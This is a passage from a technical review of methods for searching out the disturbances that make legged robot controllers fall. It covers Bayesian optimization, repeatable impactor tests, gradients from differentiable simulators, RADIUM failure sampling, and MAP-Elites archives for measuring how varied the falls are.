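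Another approach is to divide the data among many small models and combine their predictions. Splitting 10,000 results into 100 groups of 100 reduces the computation needed for fitting by a factor of about 10,000. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) combines this idea with local regions. One of its tests is a 14-parameter problem in which two simulated robot hands push objects to targets, though the search tunes a controller instead of trying to make it fail.

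### Where each trial is expensive

Bayesian optimization makes more sense when each trial takes minutes or a person has to reset the robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 83 seconds per trial in a photorealistic simulator for robot arms and 2 seconds for a simulated four-legged robot. Run one at a time, 10,000 trials would take 9.6 days in the slower simulator and 5.6 hours in the faster one. A 200-trial search would take under five hours in the slower simulator, and a few seconds of model fitting per trial would add little.

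The benefit of choosing trials carefully shrinks as the number of trials grows. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), an adaptive method chose 50 trials from a set of 824 and found 3.46 times as many failures, weighted by their impact, as spreading the trials evenly. With 700 trials, adaptive methods found nearly everything, but spreading the trials evenly still found more than 80%.

The savings can also be modest. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real trials of a robot arm, at about a minute each, and replayed them to compare ways of choosing 100 trials. They wanted to predict performance across all conditions, not find the worst one. Adaptive choice typically reached random testing's best accuracy 20 to 40 trials sooner, saving 20 to 40 minutes per task. As the model guiding that choice, a group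 of neural networks gave better results overall than the traditional Gaussian process.

### Searches on legged robots

Engineers have used Bayesian optimization on legged robots mostly to tune controllers, and less often to find failures. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists 28 uses in locomotion, such as improving gaits and jumps.

In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) searched for the walking command that a real Unitree A1 would follow worst. They varied only the commanded speed, from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.3 m/s forwards, and tested the robot in a laboratory and on grass, sand and a ramp. A negative score meant that the robot's speed overshot the command or failed to settle near it.

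To run fewer hardware trials, the team searched for the worst score in simulation and for the largest difference between simulated and real scores. The worst simulated score minus the largest difference gives a pessimistic estimate of the real robot's score. In the laboratory, this was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The worst real run there scored −0.045, so the robot failed a test it had passed in simulation, but its score was still better than the estimate. Outside the laboratory, all the failures involved slipping, and the chosen commands led to two that the team called catastrophic.

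Parashar and colleagues tested a real Unitree Go2 on commands that set its forward, sideways and turning speeds. Each search had 30 trials, the first 10 random and the rest in batches of five. They compared their own method, which used a small neural network, with an earlier one based on Gaussian processes. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced the earlier method and used it on driving data to find ten times as many problems as random testing.

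On the Go2, 60% of the new method's trials were failures, compared with 50% for the Gaussian-process method. With only two repeats, that difference could easily be chance. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which made up 20% of the new method's trials and none of the Gaussian-process method's. But the robot failed without falling, mainly by reaching the cardboard boxes around the test area, where its obstacle avoidance stopped it.

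*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, a 2026 project, is closer to the question of falls. It uses a similar loop to map the states from which a humanoid's balancing controller can recover. The program learns from rollouts, looks for states where its predictions are uncertain, runs the controller from those states and learns again. It stops when it can't find enough new such states. The resulting monitor switches the robot to its balancing controller when a fall looks likely, but a tester could use the same map to choose pushes that would put the robot in states from which it can't recover.

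### What a repeatable physical push takes

Testing pushes on hardware requires a machine that can repeat the same push. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) uses one from research on car-crash injuries. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line into the robot's torso, 99 cm above the ground. The air pressure sets the ram's speed to within 0.1 m/s over a range of 1.5 to 4.4 m/s.

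The team used a ram to hit a Digit humanoid from the front 36 times as it walked in place with one of three controllers. Foam on the ram and the robot protected the sensors. A loose tether to an overhead rail stopped the robot from hitting the floor, so an operator had to judge whether it had fallen, with help from the recorded motion. The team raised the pressure gradually and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row, so the controllers received 9, 13 and 14 impacts.

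Weng and colleagues argue that tests that strike a robot with a ram should specify the ram's momentum instead of its force, because the force depends on how long the contact lasts, which varies with the robot's response. The best controller withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

The results would have been hard to fit with a smooth model. With one controller, the robot recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s but fell at 3.216 m/s, a difference far smaller than the machine can reproduce. With another, it fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. The team didn't control which foot was on the ground at impact, which may explain some of this inconsistency. A model for such tests should therefore predict the chance of a fall at each speed rather than a sharp limit.

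Nobody appears to have used Bayesian optimization to choose the pushes in a physical test of this kind, and the impactor team left advanced testing algorithms to future work. The method would fit well in some ways, because the machine delivers one push at a time anyway and fitting a model to 36 results takes almost no computation. A tester could also start from simulated results. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) describes running exhaustive simulations first, then using a few hardware trials to train and update a Gaussian process that predicts failures.

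The main drawback of Bayesian optimization is the risk of damage. Raising the pressure step by step leaves the hardest impacts until last, while an upper-confidence-bound search might try one early because its result is uncertain. The tester would need to limit the predicted chance of a fall, or at least the increase in speed from one impact to the next.

When only speed varies, gradually increasing it may work just as well as using a model. A model is more useful when direction and timing vary too. Five speeds, eight directions and four moments in the stride make 160 combinations, and testing each once would take more than four times as many impacts as the team delivered.

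## When do gradients from a differentiable simulator help?

Bayesian optimization, CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method use only the fall score from each rollout. A differentiable simulator also computes how that score would change with a small change to any number in the disturbance. For version B with every force fixed in advance, this gives 1,000 derivatives, which together form the gradient. The tester can then change all 1,000 forces at once, in the direction that raises the score fastest, and run the next rollout.

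### How a push reaches the fall score

Let $F$ stand for one control step of the simulator, so that $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, x_t)$, where $a_t = \mu(s_t)$ is the controller's action and $x_t$ is the force. One extra newton on the 33 kg robot for one control step changes its velocity by about 0.0006 m/s. This change affects the rest of the rollout, because the robot keeps moving and the controller reacts. To find the resulting change in the next state, the program multiplies the change in the current state by the matrix

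$$A_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s_t}.$$

The first term describes what the physics would do if the controller ignored the change, and the second adds the controller's reaction. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *DiffContact*, use the same matrix to train walking controllers. By the chain rule, the effect of a force on the state at a later step $T$ is a product of these matrices:

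$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial x_t} = A_{T-1} A_{T-2} \cdots A_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}.$$

Computing this product separately for each force would repeat most of the work. Reverse-mode differentiation avoids the repetition by starting at the end of the rollout. It keeps a list $\bar s_t$ of the derivatives of the score with respect to each part of the state, and updates it from the last step to the first:

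$$\bar s_t = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_t} + A_t^{\mathsf T}\, \bar s_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx_t} = \Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\mathsf T} \bar s_{t+1}.$$

At each step the program reads off the derivatives for that step's two forces, so one backward pass over 500 steps yields all 1,000.

The running example's fall score gives a useful gradient only until the search finds its first fall. Every fall scores 180, so the gradient is zero once the robot falls. Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, saw this when they trained a four-legged robot. A fixed penalty of 200 points for falling helped PPO keep the robot up for longer, but it had no effect on training with simulator gradients. A tester who wants to find a gentler push that still makes the robot fall needs a score that varies between falls, such as the average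 tilt over the rollout.

The program also needs the controller's derivatives, so the search is no longer black-box. These derivatives are easy to get from a neural network, but harder to get from a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step.

Like Shi and colleagues' adversary, a gradient search tends to push every force to its maximum, so it needs the same limit on how fast the force can change. The gradient is also accurate only near the current disturbance, so the search has to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

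### What a gradient costs

A tester without a differentiable simulator can estimate the same 1,000 derivatives by finite differences, but this takes 1,001 rollouts: one ordinary rollout and one more for each force. Reverse-mode differentiation takes as much computation as a small, fixed number of rollouts, however many numbers describe the disturbance. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with forward-mode differentiation, where the computation grows in proportion to that number. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (Newbury, Collins and colleagues, 2024) says most differentiable simulators use reverse mode for this reason, since their users usually want the derivatives of one score with respect to many inputs.

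Computing the gradient makes a rollout slower, by an amount that depends on the task. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) reports that rollouts with gradients took 1.1 to 4.7 times as long as rollouts without them. The factor was highest for a drone that steered by camera images. For simulated drones flying in formation through a wind field described by 1,280 numbers, it was 1.7 with five drones and 1.1 with ten.

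Memory is the bigger constraint. The backward pass uses the states of the rollout in reverse order, so the program must store or recompute them. The positions and velocities of a Unitree G1 take 71 numbers per physics step, which adds up to about 0.6 MB for a rollout of 2,000 steps, or 2.3 GB for 4,096 robots. The intermediate results within each step can take far more. A common remedy is checkpointing, which stores only some states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them.

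The saving in time can be smaller than the saving in rollouts, because a simulator that runs 4,096 robots at once can do the 1,001 rollouts for finite differences in about a quarter of one batch. With reverse-mode gradients, though, the same simulator could improve thousands of different disturbances in parallel if it has enough memory.

### Contacts that change abruptly or never happen

A robot's foot can be off the ground, sticking to it or sliding along it. Kim and colleagues explain that the exact gradient describes only changes within whichever of these modes the foot is currently in. For a sticking foot, the gradient is calculated as if the foot will keep sticking, so it doesn't show whether a slightly harder push would make the foot slip, even though a slip may start the fall.

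Kim and colleagues showed the effect with a simulated point mass that had to lift off the ground, move sideways, or brake by rubbing against the ground. An optimizer with the exact gradient failed at all three tasks. With a gradient that accounted for lift-off, it solved only the first, and with one that accounted for both lift-off and sliding, it solved all three.

Contact can also give a gradient the wrong sign. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* with a point that moves down at 1 m/s, without gravity, and bounces off a surface. If the point starts 1 cm higher, it hits the surface 0.01 seconds later and ends up 1 cm lower, so the correct derivative of its final height with respect to its starting height is −1. A simple simulator reverses the velocity at the first time step after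 the point crosses the surface. Raising the starting point very slightly usually doesn't change the number of steps before the bounce, so the simulated point ends up higher by the same amount. The computed derivative is therefore +1, and shorter time steps don't correct it.

Many simulators instead model contact as a force that grows as one body sinks into another. In these simulators, shorter time steps do correct the gradient, but they slow the simulation down. Paulus and colleagues reduced this slowdown by shortening the time steps only when the physics changes quickly.

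Bodies that don't touch cause a different problem, which the same paper illustrates with a billiard shot. If the white ball misses the black one, a slightly different shot would usually miss as well, so the derivative of the black ball's position is zero and doesn't show which way to aim. Similarly, if a robot's foot clears the edge of a stair by a centimetre, the gradient doesn't show that a small push could make the robot trip.

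### Why the gradient can be flat until the robot nearly falls

Even with perfect contact gradients, the product of matrices $A_t$ can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of steps. A standard simplified model of balance, the linear inverted pendulum, shows both effects. It treats the robot as a point mass at a constant height $h$. Let $z$ be the horizontal position of the mass and $c$ the point under the foot through which the ground pushes back. Then

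$$\ddot z = \omega^2 (z - c), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h},$$

where $g = 9.81$ m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass 0.9 m above the ground, $\omega$ is 3.30 per second. Position and velocity combine into one quantity that determines whether the robot tips over:

$$\xi = z + \dot z/\omega, \qquad \dot \xi = \omega(\xi - c).$$

Without control, $c$ stays where it is and an error in $\xi$ grows by a factor of $e^{\omega t}$. In 2 seconds that is about 740, enough to turn 1 mm into 74 cm. (An error in position alone grows half as much, about 370-fold.)

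Now suppose the foot reaches 10 cm in front of the ankle, and the controller shifts the pressure point to $c = 1.5\,\xi$ whenever the foot extends that far. The error then shrinks to 1/27 of its size in 2 seconds. A forward push that changes the robot's velocity by $\Delta v$ adds $\Delta v/\omega$ to $\xi$. A push of more than 0.33 m/s adds more than 10 cm, so the pressure point can't get ahead of $\xi$ and the robot falls. The table shows how much of a small extra error at the moment of the push remains 2 seconds later.

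| Velocity change from the push | Error after 2 seconds, as a multiple of the original | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 0.04 | Recovers |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.26 | Recovers |
| 0.32 m/s | 1.3 | Recovers |
| 0.34 m/s | 740 | Falls |

Most of the change happens within the last few hundredths of a metre per second before the limit. The landscape is almost flat where a search starts from weak pushes, and the derivatives past the limit are about 20,000 times as large, so no single step size suits both regions. Gradient methods therefore often cap the length of the gradient, which prevents huge steps but doesn't make the flat region more informative.

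In version B, the effect of a force on the recovering robot halves every 0.42 seconds. A force applied 5 seconds before the robot's largest tilt has about 1/3,800 of the effect of the same force applied at the largest tilt, and forces applied afterward have no effect on the score. The gradient therefore depends mostly on forces in the second or two before the largest tilt, and most of the 1,000 derivatives are close to zero. A real robot can also take a step, which lets it survive stronger pushes but adds the contact problems described above.

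In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied the simulated four-legged Ant, controlled by a neural network with some randomness in its actions. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, even though the average score changed smoothly with the network's weights. They point out that gradient estimates from scores alone can have lower variance in such cases.

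*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) adds that a gradient can also be wrong on average near abrupt changes, and that measuring its variance doesn't reveal this error. But in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found that careful control of variance often mattered more on robot control tasks than detecting abrupt changes.

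### Remedies and what they give up

Researchers developed the following remedies to train controllers, plan movements or fit simulators to data. None of these studies searched for falls. A tester could use the remedies too, but each has a drawback that matters more in testing.

**Softened contact.** If the contact force builds up gradually, its derivative no longer jumps. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 with a contact model that multiplies the contact impulse by

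$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa d}},$$

where $d$ is how deep the foot has sunk into the ground, and is negative when the foot is above it. A small $\kappa$ makes contact soft and lets the ground push on a foot that hasn't landed yet. The team trained controllers for four movements at three settings and then ran each one five times in MuJoCo, a widely used simulator with its own contact model. The robot fell in all 20 runs at the softest setting, in 16 at the middle one and in none at the stiffest. In *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024), soft contact led a four-legged robot to hop instead of walk. A tester who softens the contact is testing the controller on different ground, which can produce falls that wouldn't happen on a hard floor.

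Stiff contact made the gradients noisy, so Aditya and colleagues averaged them. Whenever a contact force exceeded 400 N, the simulator ran ten slightly shifted copies of the robot for two control steps and continued from their average state. This reduced the variance, and training took less than a tenth as many samples as PPO. The extra copies take time and memory. The average state is also one that none of the ten copies was in, so a tester should rerun any fall found this way with averaging turned off.

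The simulator can also keep contacts hard in the rollout and soften them only in the backward pass. Kim and colleagues did this for lifting and sliding feet. They trained a controller for a 45 kg four-legged robot in 108 seconds, using 100,000 control steps, and it worked on the real robot without further training. They pushed the robot 14 times to test the finished controller, but they did not use the gradients to choose the pushes.

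Paulus and colleagues added small artificial forces between bodies that are close but not touching, again only in the backward pass. When they also applied these forces in the rollout, a simulated four-legged robot hovered above the ground. They used the method to estimate the size of a real 10 cm cube from recordings of 550 tosses. From a starting guess of 6 or 14 cm, the estimate came within about 5% of the true size with the artificial forces, but stalled or barely improved without them.

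The method also helped with planning. In a simulated tennis task where the ball would have missed both of the player's hands, the planner succeeded only with the artificial forces. Its cost did not decrease steadily, so the team kept the best of 32 attempts at each planning step instead of the last. A fall search would need the same precaution, because a softened gradient is not the true derivative of the rollout and can point in an unhelpful direction. Softening only the gradient is less dangerous than softening the rollout itself, since any fall still happens under the simulator's normal physics.

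Song and colleagues cut rollouts of 240 control steps into ten pieces of 24 steps, each lasting 0.24 seconds at 100 steps per second, and computed gradients only within each piece. In the pendulum example, an uncontrolled error grows only 2.2-fold in 0.24 seconds, compared with 740-fold in 2 seconds. But a gradient computed over 0.24 seconds doesn't account for a fall a second later. Song and colleagues acknowledge that truncating the gradient this way biases it and can limit what the robot learns.

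A learned value function, like the one in PPO, can estimate the rewards that come after a short simulation window. Short Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), the method that Aditya and colleagues built on, adds this estimate to the rewards from within the window. A fall search could train a similar network to predict the eventual fall score from the robot's state at the end of the window. The training rollouts would need to include falls or near falls, and any error in the network's gradient with respect to the robot's state would misdirect the search.

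Solutions found with simulator gradients can also be fragile. In *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for the simulated Ant with SHAC and with PPO, then varied the stiffness and damping of the ground. The SHAC controller scored higher under the best conditions, but its score fell more as conditions changed. An attack found with gradients might likewise depend on exact contact settings, so testers should repeat the attack with slightly different settings.

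**Simplified dynamics.** Song and colleagues ran each rollout in a full simulator but computed the gradients from a much simpler model, in which the body is a single rigid block and the legs only supply forces. After every step, they reset the simple model to the full simulator's state to keep the two from drifting apart. Without this reset, the robot didn't learn a useful gait.

Their method solved a walking task with about 64 robots and 200 training iterations. PPO still did worse after 1,000 iterations with 1,024 robots, which is 80 times as many simulated steps. The simple model has no abrupt contacts, but it leaves out slipping and tripping. The team also had to specify when each foot should lift and where it should land. A fall search with these gradients would be best suited to finding pushes that unbalance the trunk.

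### Sampling failures with gradients in RADIUM

Dawson and colleagues did use simulator gradients to search for failures. Their method, RADIUM, alternates between finding disturbances that make a system fail and repairing the system. It draws samples from a distribution that favours disturbances that are both likely and harmful:

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\tau\,[J^* - J(x)]_+}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the assumed probability of the disturbance, $J(x)$ is the cost of the rollout, and the system fails if the cost exceeds $J^*$. The bracket $[u]_+$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and $e^u - 1$ when it is negative. At full strength ($\tau = 1$), the probability of a disturbance is multiplied by 0.05 if its cost is 3 units below $J^*$, by 1 if its cost equals $J^*$, and by at most 2.7 however severe the failure. A mild failure that is ten times as likely as a catastrophic one will therefore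 appear in the sample more often than the catastrophic one.

RADIUM starts with $\tau$ near 0, where the samples follow $p(x)$, and raises it towards 1 over many rounds, so the samples have time to spread out before the search concentrates on failures. In each round, RADIUM adjusts a small population of candidate designs or controllers to withstand the known failures, then updates the failures to target the adjusted candidates.

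To update a failure, the gradient version uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which proposes

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \nabla \log p_{\text{fail}}(x) + \eta,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the step size and $\eta$ is random noise. Below the failure threshold, the gradient term is $\nabla \log p(x) + \tau \nabla J(x)$, so it pulls each sample towards likelier disturbances and towards higher cost at the same time. The algorithm then runs the new disturbance and accepts or rejects it at random, with better odds the higher its value of $p_{\text{fail}}$. If the gradient is zero, MALA becomes random-walk Metropolis-Hastings, which proposes steps from noise alone. RADIUM's gradient-free version uses that algorithm, so the two versions differ only in their use of gradients.

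The team compared them in 12 simulated environments with the same number of samples and four random seeds each. The tasks covered robots searching for hidden targets, drones in formation, power grids, self-driving cars, a drone avoiding obstacles, and a robot arm grasping objects. None involved a legged robot. Each disturbance consisted of between 4 and 1,280 numbers.

With gradients, RADIUM found solutions with up to 10 times lower $J$, the measure of how badly the system performs, and needed up to 2 times fewer iterations. However, a rollout with gradients took up to 4.7 times as long, so halving the iterations would save time on some tasks but increase it on others.

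Both figures are maxima and describe the whole cycle of finding and repairing failures. The gradient version also used gradients to repair the system, and the team measured the cost on 1,000 random disturbances after the repair. A lower cost may therefore be due as much to better repairs as to a better search for failures. To isolate the benefit for testing, one would have to keep the controller fixed and count the failures each sampler finds.

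Gradients helped less consistently on tasks with cameras. An ordinary gradient search for the worst disturbance did no better than a black-box method on these tasks, possibly because objects that hide one another make the gradients noisy. RADIUM's gradient version still did well, and it beat the gradient-free version on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues credit its accept-or-reject step, which discards large jumps caused by bad gradients. Abrupt contacts could cause similar jumps, so this step may be the most useful part of the method for legged robots.

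The team also proved that if the slope of the cost changes gradually enough, MALA converges in a number of steps that grows at most roughly with the square of the disturbance's length. They note that this condition does not hold when rigid bodies make contact, so the guarantee does not apply to walking on hard ground.

In a hardware test, a one-tenth-scale car had to overtake other vehicles using a camera. It failed in 5 of 20 trials before the repair and 1 of 20 afterwards. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time. The repair clearly worked in simulation, where the failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 trials. However, the original controller failed far more often on the real car than in simulation.

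### No published fall search on a legged robot

No published study appears to have searched for a legged robot's falls by differentiating through a simulator. Shi and colleagues used a learned adversary, and *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* estimated its gradients by finite differences. How well simulator gradients would find falls is therefore an open question, but the training results give some reason for optimism. Kim and colleagues trained a controller in 100,000 steps, which equals 200 rollouts of the running example. If an adversary could learn as quickly from gradients, it would need about 200 rollouts, compared with the 410,000 estimated earlier for PPO.

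A tester can check a gradient cheaply before relying on it. Pick a random direction $d$ in the space of 1,000 forces, run two more rollouts with the forces shifted by a small amount $\delta$ either way, and compare

$$\frac{J(x + \delta d) - J(x - \delta d)}{2\delta} \quad \text{with} \quad d \cdot \nabla J(x).$$

If the two disagree even for very small shifts, the gradient is not the derivative of the simulated score. If they agree for shifts of 0.01 N but not for 1 N, the gradient is correct but useless for steps of a practical size, a distinction that Shu and colleagues stress. A gradient softened only in the backward pass will usually fail this check by design, so a better test is whether following it raises the score in ordinary rollouts.

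The pendulum example also suggests starting a gradient search from a push that almost topples the robot, because a gentle push gives the search little gradient to follow. A tester could find such pushes with random testing or CMA-ES, then use gradients to adjust the timing and direction of the forces.

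## Which methods find many kinds of falls?

A gradient search that starts from a push that almost topples the robot will usually find a fall caused by a similar push. After engineers fix the controller to prevent that fall, the robot may still fall when someone pushes it from behind or when a knee buckles. To find those falls too, a tester needs either a search that rewards variety or several searches with different starting points or objectives.

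### Why one search keeps finding the same fall

If a 280 N push from the left topples the robot in version A, a 285 N push from almost the same direction probably will too. A search that only maximizes the fall score can stay in such a region, as the cross-entropy example showed, and the tester may end up with 500 falls that all require the same repair.

The single worst disturbance is often uninformative. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, point out that it tends to be easy to find and unlikely to occur, such as a person steering an assistive robot arm in the wrong direction the whole time. They would rather know how much steering error the robot tolerates before it fails, and how this tolerance changes with the robot's surroundings.

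A count of falls does not reveal this repetition. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, warn that a search can find more failures without finding more distinct ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, note that many searches start from failures recorded during training, so a raw count includes both old and new failures. They count a failure as novel only if its settings differ from those of every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. This test is still lenient, since a push of 280.001 N would count as novel next to one of 280 N.

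Searching for more failures can reduce variety. Parashar and colleagues tested this on a vision system for cars by removing parts of their method. Without the parts that encourage variety, 32% of trials were failures, but the method scored 0.48 on a measure of how spread out they were. A version that looked only for unfamiliar conditions scored 0.91, but 11% of its trials were failures. The full method was in between, with 24% failures and a score of 0.78.

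### Measuring variety

One measure of variety is grid coverage. The tester chooses descriptors, which are numbers or categories that describe a rollout, divides their possible values into cells, and counts the cells that contain at least one fall. For example, 12 push directions and four body parts that could hit the ground first give a grid of 48 cells. If 500 falls land in the same cell, that cell still counts once. The result depends on the size of the cells, so two searches can be compared only on the same grid.

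Clustering groups similar falls without a grid. Xu and colleagues recorded the torso height of a simulated humanoid at every step and padded the shorter recordings with zeros. They sorted the recordings into a chosen number of groups, $k$, with the k-means algorithm and counted how many groups each search had reached. Torso height doesn't show whether the robot fell left or right, and the padding makes two identical falls look different if one happens later. K-means also produces $k$ groups even if all the falls are alike. To avoid relying on one value of $k$, the team repeated the count for every value from 2 to 40.

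A measure based on the distance between failures, like the one Parashar and colleagues used, doesn't need cells or groups, but it can give a higher score to a search that finds less varied falls. Suppose a descriptor runs from 0 to 1. If half the falls are at 0 and half at 1, the average squared distance between two falls is 0.5. If the falls are spread evenly along the range, they are more varied, but the average is only 0.17.

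To decide when to stop, a tester can track the number of new failure modes per thousand rollouts. For example, if a search has found 20 modes after 1,000 rollouts, 26 after 2,000 and 27 after 3,000, the rate has dropped from 20 to 6 to 1. This suggests that the search has little left to find, though the controller may have other weaknesses. For random testing, the chance that the next fall belongs to a new mode can be calculated with the Good–Turing estimate, which is roughly the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of falls. If 5 of 100 random falls are the only ones of their kind, the next fall has about a 5% chance of being a new kind. The estimate doesn't apply to guided searches, because their falls are not independent draws from one distribution.

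### Repeating the search with new starts or rewards

The simplest way to find different attacks is to run the search again. Shi and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, because each of their adversaries settled on one strategy. Starting from different random network weights may lead to a different attack, but the tester can't control which one. Changing the reward gives the tester more control.

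They showed this with false commands and orientation errors. With the reward weights described earlier, the adversary made the robot fall. When they kept only the penalty for each step without a failure, the adversary made the robot's body collide with a front leg. When they added back the torque term, with a weight of 20 instead of 5, it forced a knee motor past its torque limit as the robot landed on one foot.

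Only one of these three kinds of damage is a fall. The reward that led to the leg collision had no term for collisions, so the adversary probably found whichever failure was easiest to reach. The team acknowledges that the approach is not guaranteed to find all of a controller's weaknesses.

Another option is to fix each weakness before searching again, as Shi and colleagues did in the one-sided push test described earlier. They repeated the process on a controller trained only with pushes from within 45 degrees of straight ahead or behind. The first adversary pushed it to the left. After the team trained the controller to resist that attack, a second adversary pushed it to the right. Finding each new failure mode this way requires another adversary and another round of controller training.

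In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, Tang, Tan and Harada (2020) used restarts on a larger scale. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Laikago, to chase a small target. They used CMA-ES to train 16 targets to escape, starting each from new random weights. They also varied how close the robot had to come to catch each target, from 0.5 to 1 m, because a short distance encourages sudden dodges and a long one encourages wide circles. The targets learned to run at full speed, to circle, or to wait and then dodge so that the robot overshot.

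The team trained one robot against eight of these targets, plus one that stood still, and another robot against a single opponent. In 100 chases of the eight targets held back for testing, the robot trained on many opponents caught 98% and the robot trained on one caught 51%. The single opponent relied on dodging sideways, and the robot learned to counter it by running fast but not by turning sharply. Repairing a controller against one kind of fall could similarly leave it vulnerable to others. However, the targets did not push the robot, and the team did not count how many distinct strategies the 16 targets had learned.

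Restarts work well only if each failure mode is reasonably easy to reach. If a single search finds a particular mode 20% of the time, eight searches have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. At 5%, that chance drops to 34%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 searches. Running 59 searches is practical for version A, where a simulator can run hundreds of CMA-ES searches in parallel, but training 59 reinforcement-learning adversaries at 410,000 rollouts each would take 24 million rollouts.

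### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

MAP-Elites is the best-known quality-diversity algorithm. These algorithms keep an archive, which holds the best solution found for each cell of a grid.

For version A, the rows could be 12 push directions, each covering 30 degrees. The columns could be the body part that hits the ground first: knee, pelvis, torso or head. A fifth column for rollouts without a fall stores near misses, which gives 60 cells in total. Since every fall scores 180, the archive keeps the push with the smallest impulse in each fall cell. In the no-fall column it keeps the push that tilted the trunk furthest. The search then works as follows:

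1. Run 200 random pushes and place each in the cell that matches its direction and outcome.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its push.
3. Change the copy's four numbers slightly and run a rollout.
4. Find the cell that matches the result. Store the new push if the cell is empty or if the new push is better than the stored one.
5. Return to step 2 until the rollouts run out.

Suppose one cell holds a push from the right of 280 N for 0.18 seconds, an impulse of 50.4 N·s, which made the robot land on a knee. A slightly changed copy, 265 N for 0.17 seconds, causes the same kind of fall with a smaller impulse, 45.1 N·s, so it replaces the original. Another copy starts a tenth of a second later and makes the robot land on its pelvis. If the cell for that kind of fall is empty, the push fills it and becomes a starting point for further changes. The finished archive shows roughly how gentle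 a push can be and still cause each kind of fall.

An archive is most useful for descriptors that are known only after the rollout. A tester who wants falls from every direction can run a separate search for each direction, but can't choose in advance which body part will land first. Random testing may also produce some outcomes only rarely, however evenly it samples the pushes.

An empty cell is hard to interpret, because the fall may be impossible or the search may have missed it. A push that toppled the robot once by luck can also occupy a cell permanently, so the tester should rerun the stored pushes. In *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning*, Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues (2024) did this with stored controllers, running each one 50 times and building a corrected archive from the results.

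An archive can also go out of date when the controller changes. Xu and colleagues took starting poses recorded while a humanoid controller was still in training and reran them with the finished controller. Of the roughly 750 poses that had caused a fall, 439 no longer did, while 406 poses that had not caused a fall now did.

### A test with a robot arm and a joystick

The clearest comparison of MAP-Elites with other searches comes from human-robot interaction. Fontaine and Nikolaidis simulated a robot arm that helps a person reach for a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, and the robot guesses which of two or three bottles they want. The search varied the bottles' positions and five steering errors, a total of 9 numbers with two bottles and 11 with three. It looked for slow runs, and each run was limited to 10 seconds.

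The archives had about 2,500 cells. The first descriptor was the distance from the person's bottle to the nearest other bottle. The second was either the total steering error or a "rationality" estimate of how directly the person steered. Each search was run five times, with 10,000 simulations per run. The table shows the average share of cells filled.

| Search | Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Distance and steering error, 2 bottles | Distance and steering error, 3 bottles |
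|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.3% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% |

CMA-ES filled fewer cells than random testing in two of the three archives, even though it restarted with larger batches to encourage exploration. It was still good at finding slow runs. In the archive for steering error with two bottles, the average time per filled cell works out at 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random testing. Filled cells include runs in which the robot succeeded, so 63% coverage does not mean the robot failed in 63% of the cells.

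The archive also revealed an unexpected failure. When one bottle stood behind the other, the robot could stop at the nearer one even though the person steered almost perfectly towards the far one. The team traced this to a formula that made the robot favour the nearest bottle too strongly. Removing part of the formula fixed the problem in simulation. The team also reproduced failures generated in simulation on a real arm. A search for the worst case could have missed this bottle failure, because large steering errors cause equally long delays.

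### Archives with CMA-ES, gradients and predictions

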